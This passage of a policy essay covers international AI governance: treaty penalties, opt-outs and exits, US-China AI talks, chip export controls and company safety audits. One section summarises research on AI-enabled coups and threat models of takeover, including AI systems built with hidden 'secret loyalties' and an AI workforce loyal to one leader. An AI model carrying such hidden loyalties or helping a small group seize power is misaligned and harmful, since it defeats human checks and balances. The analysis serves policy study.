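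The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is the best-known example of using trade restrictions to bring outsiders into a treaty. From 1990 its members could not import the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-members. The treaty also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that obeyed the treaty's limits could be exempt. The protocol took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no country had to go first. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

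Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for this, but China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to help pay for developing countries' compliance. The United States, the leading producer, also had its own reasons to act. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would gain more than $1.3 trillion by cutting the chemicals even if nobody else did, at a cost of about $21 billion. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think it would benefit from restraining its own AI developers unilaterally. The protocol is good evidence that penalties and payments can bring in the rest of the world once the leading countries want a treaty, but it provides little evidence about leading countries that don't want one.

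The economist William Nordhaus tested the idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015) by simulating a club of countries that agreed on a minimum carbon price and charged a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Without a tariff, no club that made significant emissions cuts was stable. At carbon prices of $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all 15 regions in the model. At $50 a ton, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff left participation well short of what the club needed.

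The required penalty therefore rises with the cost of compliance. To the United States and China, giving up a lead in AI probably looks more like the $100 case than the $25 one. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and proposed changing trade law to forbid retaliation. That assumption would be unsafe for AI. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which many high-tech industries need, and suspended them weeks later as part of a trade truce with the United States.

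### When a penalty makes consent nominal

A government that signs a treaty only to escape trade penalties has still legally consented to it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure as well, but the conference that adopted the convention settled for a declaration condemning such pressure.

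A more useful test compares an outsider's position with what it would have been without the treaty. In the club of ten equal states, a lone outsider gets 4.5 after penalties, which is still better than the 0 it would get with no treaty, because the penalty removes only part of its gain from free-riding. An outsider facing the club that the leaders refused to join gets −1.75, so joining would spare it harm that the club itself would cause. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats in a similar way in a 1969 essay on coercion. On this view, consent becomes nominal when refusing leaves a state clearly worse off than it would have been without the treaty, and by more than it can reasonably bear.

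The test works less well in practice, because governments disagree about how much they gain from other countries' restraint. A state that thinks AI is fairly safe will see any penalty as a pure loss. What the penalty covers and whether the state had a say in the rules also matter. Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it followed the limits to protect its trade. The rules were sensible and the penalties mostly covered the restricted chemicals, but Taiwan had no vote on them. An AI club that denied outsiders large clusters of chips would be easier to defend than one that also cut off the software their hospitals use.

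Pressure can also come from outside a treaty. In August 2026 The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* described a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI. In it, the department warned them against "duplicative initiatives" and wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft did not name China or WAICO, and Washington had not yet sent it. Such a letter would have little effect on a country with its own AI industry, but a country that needed American chips and Chinese models might well read it as a threat, even though it mentioned no penalty.

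### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Since outsiders have little leverage over the United States and China, any real restraint would probably have to start with an agreement between them. During Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts. The White House account uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese account uses "AI".

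The next meeting was due by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November as the date. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

An incident channel could be very useful if an AI system in one country attacked networks in the other, because the governments could ask each other what had happened before assuming the attack was deliberate. But it does not limit what either of them builds. It might make it easier for them to trust each other, but each would still gain just as much by staying outside the regime.

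Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. The commitment would be important if it held, but neither side has proposed a way to check it.

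### Whether a two-power deal would be voluntary for everyone else

Other countries might at first have little reason to object to a deal between the two leaders in the example. If only the leaders complied, each would get 8 − 7 = 1, and the other eight states would get 8 each without complying. But the leaders would get 3 each if everyone complied, so they would have a reason to press the others to join. Complying leaves an ordinary state 2.75 worse off than not complying. If each leader could impose a penalty of 1.5, for example by withholding chips, the combined penalty of 3 would exceed that loss, and all eight would sign and get 7. They would be far better off than with no deal but slightly worse off than if the leaders had complied alone, and they might have had no part in writing the rules.

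Something like this happened with nuclear weapons. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other countries got them to add a promise of negotiations on disarmament and stronger language on access to peaceful nuclear technology. These countries could not enforce the promise, and many still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept it. Countries could also stay out of the treaty, as France and China did until 1992 and India, Pakistan and Israel always have. Pressure on most other countries to join grew as suppliers of nuclear technology made their exports conditional on safeguards.

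The United States and China would need few other signatures at first, since hardly any other country can train a frontier model. That would give the rest of the world less influence over the terms than the non-nuclear states had over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967. As training became cheaper, more countries would be able to build dangerous systems. The two powers would then need those countries' cooperation and have more reason to offer them a say in the rules or to punish those that refused.

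## Whether members can still say no after joining

A country that joins an AI treaty, willingly or under pressure, may later dislike a new rule or elect a government that wants to leave. Thiel most fears a world state that nobody can escape, so his argument depends heavily on what members can still refuse after joining.

### Reservations, opt-outs, vetoes and exits

States can refuse in four ways. A reservation lets a state join a treaty without accepting all of it. An opt-out lets a member reject a new rule and stay in. A veto stops the rule for everyone. Withdrawal ends all of a state's obligations, usually after a notice period.

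The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides default rules for treaties that do not set their own. It defines a reservation as a statement that "purports to exclude or to modify the legal effect of certain provisions", as quoted in *Article 19 Formulation of reservations*, a chapter in a legal commentary. A state can make a reservation when it joins a treaty, unless the treaty forbids reservations or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Other members that do not object within twelve months count as having accepted it, according to the copy of the convention on italaw, a website for arbitration lawyers.

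Arms control treaties often forbid reservations because one exception can ruin the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows none to its main articles. The United States got around this with its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection.

By default, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, which protects members well. The rule on leaving is stricter. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, a state must give at least twelve months' notice, according to the text reproduced by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African states. A state can also leave if all the other members agree or, rarely,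 if circumstances have changed fundamentally.

In practice this strictness has hardly mattered. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* says there is no known case of an organisation refusing to let a member leave, whatever its treaty said. The World Health Organization (WHO) comes closest to an exception.

### Health rules that bind members who stay silent

The WHO's International Health Regulations legally require countries to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them. The World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, can change the regulations without waiting for governments to ratify each update. A change binds every country that does not reject it by a deadline. The International Maritime Organization uses a similar procedure to avoid the same wait.

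A government that wants to reject a whole amendment only has to notify the WHO's director-general. Rejecting part of one, through a reservation, is harder. Under the World Health Assembly's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022), if a third of the other states object to the reservation within three months and the government does not withdraw it, the Assembly can refuse it by majority vote. Even then, the amendment does not bind that government until it withdraws the reservation.

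The 2022 changes, which the United States proposed, also cut the time for rejecting later amendments from 18 months to 10. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected this change, so they kept the 18-month deadline.

In June 2024 the Assembly adopted a larger set of amendments by consensus, after governments had submitted more than 300 proposals. They created a top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". They also required each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and set up a committee of member states to help carry them out. The United States rejected the amendments the day before the deadline, 19 July 2025. In a joint statement, the Department of Health and Human Services and the State Department complained of undue influence on American health policy and pointed out that the amendments would have bound the United States even though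 it was leaving the WHO.

Ten other countries also rejected the amendments, including Germany, Canada and Brazil. Seven of the eleven did so because their constitutions required parliamentary approval first, and they planned to accept later. Their reason is a better argument against opt-out rules than any in the American statement, because ten months can be too short for a parliament to give its approval. A less careful government could let the deadline pass and bind its country without a vote.

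Opt-outs also leave different countries under different rules. The health regulations can still work under those conditions because most of their value comes from shared information. But a limit on AI training would achieve very little if the United States had opted out.

### The fear of a health world government

HHS's press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), made much stronger claims than the joint statement. It said the new rules would let the WHO "order global lockdowns". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., warned in a video of a "technocratic control system". FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) compared these claims with the text of the rules.

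| Claim | What the amended regulations provide |
|---|---|
| The WHO could order lockdowns and travel restrictions | The director-general can issue recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice" |
| Health IDs, vaccine passports and a central database would prepare the way for worldwide medical surveillance | A standard format for vaccination certificates, which countries may keep on paper, and no database |
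| Countries would sign over their power in emergencies | States keep the sovereign right to make their own health laws, and the new committee cannot punish them |

In a more careful argument, Kennedy admitted that many of the amendments were not binding but said that countries would find them hard to resist in practice. Ayelet Berman, a health law specialist in Singapore, partly agreed, telling FactCheck.org that governments that ignore WHO advice may face a political backlash. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO had influence over its members without the powers Kennedy described. Several governments imposed border closures and lockdowns that it had not recommended, and it could not make China share better information.

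Article 22 of the WHO Pandemic Agreement (WHO, 2025), a separate treaty, was written to rule out such powers explicitly. It says that nothing in the agreement gives WHO staff "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a member's laws or policies. It lists travel bans, vaccination mandates and lockdowns among the measures they cannot impose.

An AI treaty could usefully copy this clause, because a judge would struggle to find an implied power that the treaty expressly denies. The clause would not stop members from granting that power later, but ordinary amendments to the Pandemic Agreement bind only the countries that accept them. Members can decide to use a faster procedure for technical annexes, under which an annex binds any country that does not object within six months.

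Even with the clause, the agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Negotiators were still working on the annex in November 2026 and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

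### An exit the WHO has not accepted

President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO on 20 January 2025. The US health department, HHS, says in *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* that the country formally left on 22 January 2026, but the WHO disagrees. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it had paid its dues in full for the current fiscal year.

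The United States had not paid what it owed the World Health Organization (WHO). Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* put the debt for 2024–25 at about $280 million, while Stobbe and Shastri (2026), in *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO*, gave a figure of over $130 million. In May 2026 an Assembly committee agreed to suspend the country's voting rights a year later if it still owed the money. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, said that in the WHO's view the United States remains a member until it pays.

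Argentina, which also announced its departure, had never reserved a right to leave. In May 2026 Paraguay asked the Assembly to recognise Argentina's exit, while a group led by Norway wanted to keep the matter ambiguous. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that, as a compromise, the Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and declared further action undesirable for now. The WHO had done much the same when seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave in 1949 and 1950. It called them inactive members and later let them return after they paid a fraction of what they owed.

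On paper, the WHO comes fairly close to point 7 of the seven-point test, since most of its members have no clear right to leave. But it could not stop the United States from leaving. The WHO had to cut its base budget by 21% and lay off nearly a quarter of its staff, and the only penalty it could threaten was the loss of a vote that Washington no longer wanted. A missing exit clause is worrying only if the organisation or its other members can make a country stay.

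### How often states leave

Countries rarely withdraw from international organisations. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) used a database they had built, mainly from news reports, of departures from 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022. They counted 387 voluntary withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide. About half of the countries that left later returned. According to Good Authority, 127 countries have left at least one organisation, but only 90 of the organisations, or 17%, have lost a member this way.

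The rarity of withdrawals does not by itself show that members are free to leave, because countries might stay out of satisfaction or because leaving would hurt them too much. Two other findings are more informative. Countries are no more likely to leave organisations with strong powers than those with weak ones, which casts doubt on the idea that states leave mainly to escape growing authority. States also carried out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw, often because they were using the threat to bargain. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect.

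Threatening to leave works best for countries that the others cannot easily replace. When an economically or politically powerful state leaves, others are more likely to follow. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years. An AI agency that lost the United States might quickly lose other members too. By threatening to leave, the United States could win concessions that Kenya could not.

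The American withdrawals of 2025–26 are unusual in scale, though less so than the number of bodies suggests. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country out of 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* explains that for the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending participation or funding. Some of these, such as the UN University, have no member states, so not all 66 withdrawals end a membership.

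Only six of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations by Good Authority's definition. The United States belongs to about 90 such organisations and had previously left only 18, never more than two in one year. It has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice and returned both times, and a third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. A government has less need to leave a body whose decisions it can block, and the United States is staying in the UN itself, where it has a veto in the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the most votes.

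### Brexit and the price of leaving

Britain's departure from the European Union is the best-known case of a country leaving a body with real authority. British voters chose to leave in June 2016, and the government gave notice in March 2017, which started a two-year countdown under the Lisbon Treaty's exit clause. Nobody seriously disputed Britain's right to go. In 2018 the EU's court ruled that Britain could also cancel its notice without the other members' consent. After three extensions, Britain left on 31 January 2020.

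Britain left the EU lawfully, but leaving was expensive. Britain agreed to pay its share of commitments it had made as a member, which the Treasury at first estimated at £35–39 billion. Goods moving from Great Britain to Northern Ireland faced new checks, because neither side wanted a hard border with the Republic of Ireland. Britain's budget watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, estimated that weaker trade with the EU would eventually reduce productivity by about 4% compared with staying in the EU.

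When Britain left the EU, it mainly lost membership benefits that no country has a right to keep after leaving, so most of its losses were not a punishment. But it couldn't simply return to its position before joining in 1973, because businesses had spent decades building supply chains around membership. An AI agency that gave members shared computing power or advanced models would create a similar dependence, and leaving would become harder every year even if nobody changed the exit clause.

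### Leaving just before breaking the rules

An easy exit protects sovereignty, but it also lets a state keep a treaty's benefits until it is ready to do what the treaty forbids. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. The member must give its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council, but does not need their agreement.

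North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After inspections began in 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

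The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. The other members have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

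The exit clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably gets too much blame for North Korea's nuclear test. North Korea expelled inspectors while it was still a member, so a ban on leaving would not have kept them there. Other governments had 45 months to respond between the withdrawal and the test, far longer than any normal notice period. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. The treaty failed mainly because the major powers could not agree on what to do.

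Democracies also leave treaties to do what those treaties forbid. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later the United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska. This was lawful, and a government close to building a powerful AI system could do the same. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data exclude exits from treaties that have no organisation of their own, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so their reassuring figures are weak evidence about the cases that matter most for AI.

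### Designs between a locked door and an open one

Existing treaties already combine different freedoms, and an AI treaty could mix them in new ways.

| Treaty | New rules | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Bind members that do not reject them within ten months | No clause |
| Pandemic Agreement | Bind members that accept them, with a possible opt-out procedure for technical annexes | After two years in force for that member, on one year's notice |
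| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Each recognised nuclear power can veto an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it | Three months' notice |
| European Union | Majority votes bind all members on many subjects, though a few have negotiated exemptions | Two years after notice, unless both sides agree on another date |

Requiring longer notice before withdrawal is the simplest change. If a country waits until its withdrawal takes effect and then begins a 100-day training run, three months' notice gives the others about six months to respond before the run finishes. Twelve months' notice gives them about fifteen, roughly the time between the IAEA's finding against Iran and the first sanctions.

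However, the country could spend that year lawfully buying chips and building data centres. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, the country would also need only about a third as many chips by the end of the year. A long notice period also binds a country with an honest complaint as firmly as one that plans to break the rules.

Continuing inspection after exit would help more, because the other members could see what the departing country was building. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements last only as long as a state remains in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2009 the Security Council urged exporters of nuclear equipment to require that safeguards on whatever they had sold continue even if the buyer ended its agreement with the IAEA. AI chips could come with the same condition. The buyer would accept it at the time of sale,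 and it would stop mattering after a few years as the chips became obsolete. But it would not cover a country that made its own chips, and a buyer that had accepted it could still expel the inspectors.

The 2009 resolution also encouraged suppliers to claim a right to take back their equipment. This would have made little difference to North Korea, which had produced its plutonium in a reactor it built itself. For AI, the usefulness of such a right would depend on what the agency had shared. A country can ship chips back, but nobody can be sure that it has deleted every copy of a model, and its engineers will remember what they learned. An agency could avoid much of this problem by running the models on its own computers and cutting off a member's access the day it left.

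Members could also agree in advance on the consequences of leaving. The WHO's 1948 condition on American withdrawal is a poor model. It was clear, and the United States had written it, but it relied on the departing country to pay. An AI treaty would do better to use measures the remaining members could carry out themselves, such as stopping chip exports to the departing country and lifting their own treaty limits.

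Those two measures would mostly put the departing country where it would have been without the treaty, so it would still have a real right to leave. A threat of force, which the MIRI draft keeps as a last resort, would leave it with little real right to do so. People who share the drafters' fear of superintelligence may think the threat is justified, but others could reasonably call the draft's exit clause a formality.

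A treaty could reduce the conflict by setting different exit rules for different parts. Countries might be able to leave its work on standards and evaluation within a few months, but have to give a year's notice and accept continuing inspections before leaving the limit on training. Only the part where one country's departure endangers the others would then be hard to leave. But none of these provisions could keep the United States or China in the treaty against its will. If either decided to leave, the notice period would mainly give the other time to prepare.

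## Whether refusing global institutions prevents concentrated power

A country that stays out of an AI agency escapes that agency's rules, but its refusal does not guarantee that power stays dispersed enough to prevent the world state Thiel fears. Caplan's lasting tyranny could begin without a treaty, and so could most versions of Bostrom's singleton. A single country could gain worldwide control through a decisive lead in AI, or a small group could seize power in the leading country. Either might be easier if no outside body were watching.

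### One state with a decisive lead

In the first route, a country's developers pull ahead and use their AI to speed up AI research. Their lead grows until it gives the country overwhelming economic and military power, and other governments can no longer refuse what it asks.

The second step is the most disputed. Suppose one country follows the same path as another but is always six months behind. If AI capability doubles every 12 months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If automated research cuts the doubling time to three months, the leader is four times as capable, and at one month it is 64 times as capable. The follower can therefore end up too far behind in capability to compete, even though the delay is still six months. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, discussed on a Future of Life Institute podcast whether one country could outgrow the rest of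 the world.

Rivals may catch up before that happens. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests, and published its weights for anyone to copy. Rivals can also hire the leader's staff or steal its models. Research needs chips, electricity and experiments, which nobody can double every month, so the leader may slow down while its rivals are still gaining.

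Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to world domination. The United States did not achieve it in the four years when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and a leader today would also have to survive retaliation. China had roughly 600 warheads at the start of 2025. If all were launched, a defence that stopped each one 99% of the time would still let through about six on average. Its chance of stopping them all would be about 1 in 400, assuming each interception succeeds or fails independently.

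These objections give good reason to doubt a sudden conquest, but less reason to doubt a gradual loss of independence. A country does not need to defeat China's missiles to dominate states that have none, or to make most of the world depend on its AI.

### A small group without the usual helpers

Even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse.

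They are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects would be the likeliest to misuse it, even in established democracies. The report describes three risk factors:

- An AI workforce could be loyal to one leader. A president who replaced officials and soldiers with such systems would no longer need many people to obey.
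- AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A developer's chief executive might build one into a model that the army later used.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. They could plan and carry out a coup with help that nobody else could match.

The group could then carry out a coup by gaining control of the AI, giving it work that people used to do, and waiting until nobody is left who could stop it by refusing to cooperate. An elected leader could do this without soldiers, using AI to find legal pretexts, monitor opponents and gradually weaken the courts.

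The result would be a national dictatorship, which would become worldwide only if the country also had a decisive lead. The two routes are therefore most dangerous together, since whoever took control of the leading country's best AI would also gain its advantage over other countries.

The obvious objection here too is that if several companies have similar models, a plotter at one of them faces opponents with equally good advice and defences. Armies also adopt technology slowly, and a government could buy its systems from several suppliers. On the podcast, Davidson suggests remedies including monitoring and using AI itself to preserve checks and balances. An AI trained to refuse unlawful orders could even be a better safeguard than a frightened soldier. But all this depends on someone checking how the systems were trained, and a head of state or chief executive who wanted personal control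 would have a strong motive to prevent that.

### Rules that cross borders without a treaty

Refusing global institutions also leaves countries exposed to rules that other governments write. American controls on AI chips are the strongest example. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can regulate many foreign-made chips because they were designed or made with American technology.

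The policy has moved in both directions. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules for certain chips bound for China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. One condition was that a product's shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) emphasised that some licence requirements depend on where a company is headquartered, so they can apply to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country.

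A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main changes:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau.
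- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying customers whose headquarters are in the United States.
- Data centres that already provide this much computing to the restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- The Biden administration's unenforced controls on model weights are formally gone, but the worldwide reach of the chip controls remains.

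The threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach it. Running for 100 days at 40% efficiency, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about half a percent of what Grok 4 needed, so the rule covers far more than frontier training.

The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicted that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train models in Malaysian and Thai data centres. Those data centres would lose business too, although neither country had agreed to any limit. An American cloud company in Malaysia can use the exception, while a Malaysian competitor needs Washington's permission. Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reported that Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business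 hub" while it was still reviewing the details with US officials.

A treaty with the same rule would have given these governments a vote, or at least the right not to sign. Instead, they can send comments until 19 January 2027, like any member of the public. They could avoid the rule by giving up chips that depend on American technology, but few countries have a good substitute.

The European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers that put models on the European market, and can also cover a foreign system whose output people use in the EU. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies often adopt the European standard everywhere because making two versions costs more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Her theory predicts this only when a company cannot easily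 separate its markets. Companies can instead withhold products from Europe, as Meta did with some of its new models in 2024.

These rules cover particular products and leave other countries' laws in place, so neither Washington nor Brussels governs the world through them. But an American licence requirement may matter more to a company in Brazil than any United Nations statement on AI.

### Dependence as "AI sovereignty"

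Some governments hope to become more independent by building AI services on foreign models and chips. Kratsios appealed to this idea, often called "AI sovereignty", when he offered American technology in New Delhi. Using the best available models can give a country abilities it would otherwise lack. In Krasner's terms, the country also keeps its legal sovereignty, but it may lose control over whether those services keep working.

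On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department imposed it by sending a letter to one company, without a new law or any agreement with another government. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, called this use of export controls unprecedented and noted that it forced the models out of public access.

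DW reported that Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners. The government cited national security, and its worries about the models' hacking abilities may have been justified. But a hospital or ministry abroad that relied on the models had no say in these decisions and no way to appeal them. A country can reduce the risk of losing access by using several suppliers or by running an open model on its own computers, though the open model may be less capable.

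### Audits that report to the company's own board

The US government has chosen a much lighter approach to the companies' internal safety work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment. An internal team checks this work, and an outside auditor also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

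The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it and that Congress was deadlocked over legislation. Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) noted in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The companies agreed to meet regularly about standards, but each auditor reports to the company that hired it.

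According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in early December to hire the auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board review by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such assessments, but the question is a good one. Financial auditors also report to a committee of the board, but listed companies in the United States must publish the auditor's opinion, and regulators can punish a dishonest auditor.

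These audits could catch careless security or a model that hacks into other systems, but they are a poor defence against a chief executive who wants personal control. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its board cannot easily act against him. Government vetting of models has similar limits. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration would keep secret how it vets frontier models before release. Company leaders and heads of state are two of the groups that Davidson and colleagues thought most likely to stage a coup, and here each oversees much of its own conduct. Leo XIV's worry that technology companies have become the highest level of power in the digital world covers the companies but not the governments.

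### Inspecting AI and building it

Only some kinds of international body could supply the missing outside check. An inspectorate examines AI that others build, while a joint project builds AI and so has the capability itself. The Baruch Plan of 1946 combined the two roles, since its proposed Authority would have owned the dangerous nuclear plants as well as carrying out inspections. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

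The difference between an inspectorate and a joint AI project matters most if someone corrupts the body. A corrupt inspectorate could ignore a violation or leak secrets. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which badly damaged trust in the inspectors. This abuse was serious, but it gave nobody a new weapon. Someone who captured a joint AI project, however, could control the most powerful AI in the world.

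Supporters of joint projects know this, and some see one as a way to prevent dictatorship. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

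Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the organisation that Western governments created in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites. It argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. The American company Comsat began with about 61% of Intelsat's shares and votes. The first agreements were temporary, and the permanent ones that followed in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. The United States could therefore start the project on its own terms, and other countries gained influence later.

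Bostrom has proposed a different model called open global investment. Companies would continue to build AGI under government rules, but people and institutions around the world could buy shares in those companies. He thinks this would be easier to arrange than a new international organisation, especially if AGI is only a few years away.

| | Intelsat-style project | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|
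| Builder | One project, which a small group of democracies would found | One or more companies |
| Ownership | Member countries hold equity, with 52% for the United States | Private and public investors from many countries |
| Voting | In proportion to equity | By shareholders, under company law |
| Outside developers | The members would ban frontier training outside the project | May compete, within the rules of their own governments |
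| Safeguards | Strong information security, and divided control of chips and model weights | Stronger corporate governance, regulation, and protection against governments seizing the company |

In the first model, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any simple majority vote alone. If major decisions required two-thirds, it would need partners with about another 15%, and the others could block it. But votes only matter if the project's staff and machines obey them. Splitting control of the weights between countries is therefore a more important safeguard than the voting rule, because a government that seized the data centres on its own territory would still lack a working AI model.

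Bostrom's model would distribute profits more widely than power. Foreign shareholders would have a claim on the company's wealth, but the host government could still regulate the company, restrict its exports or seize it. Founders can also keep control through shares with extra votes, as they have at Google's parent company and Meta. Critics have asked what would stop a company from using its AGI to take over. Bostrom answers that governments would regulate the companies or form partnerships with them. This helps if the government is trustworthy, but it doesn't address the case where the head of state is the danger.

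### The case against any single project

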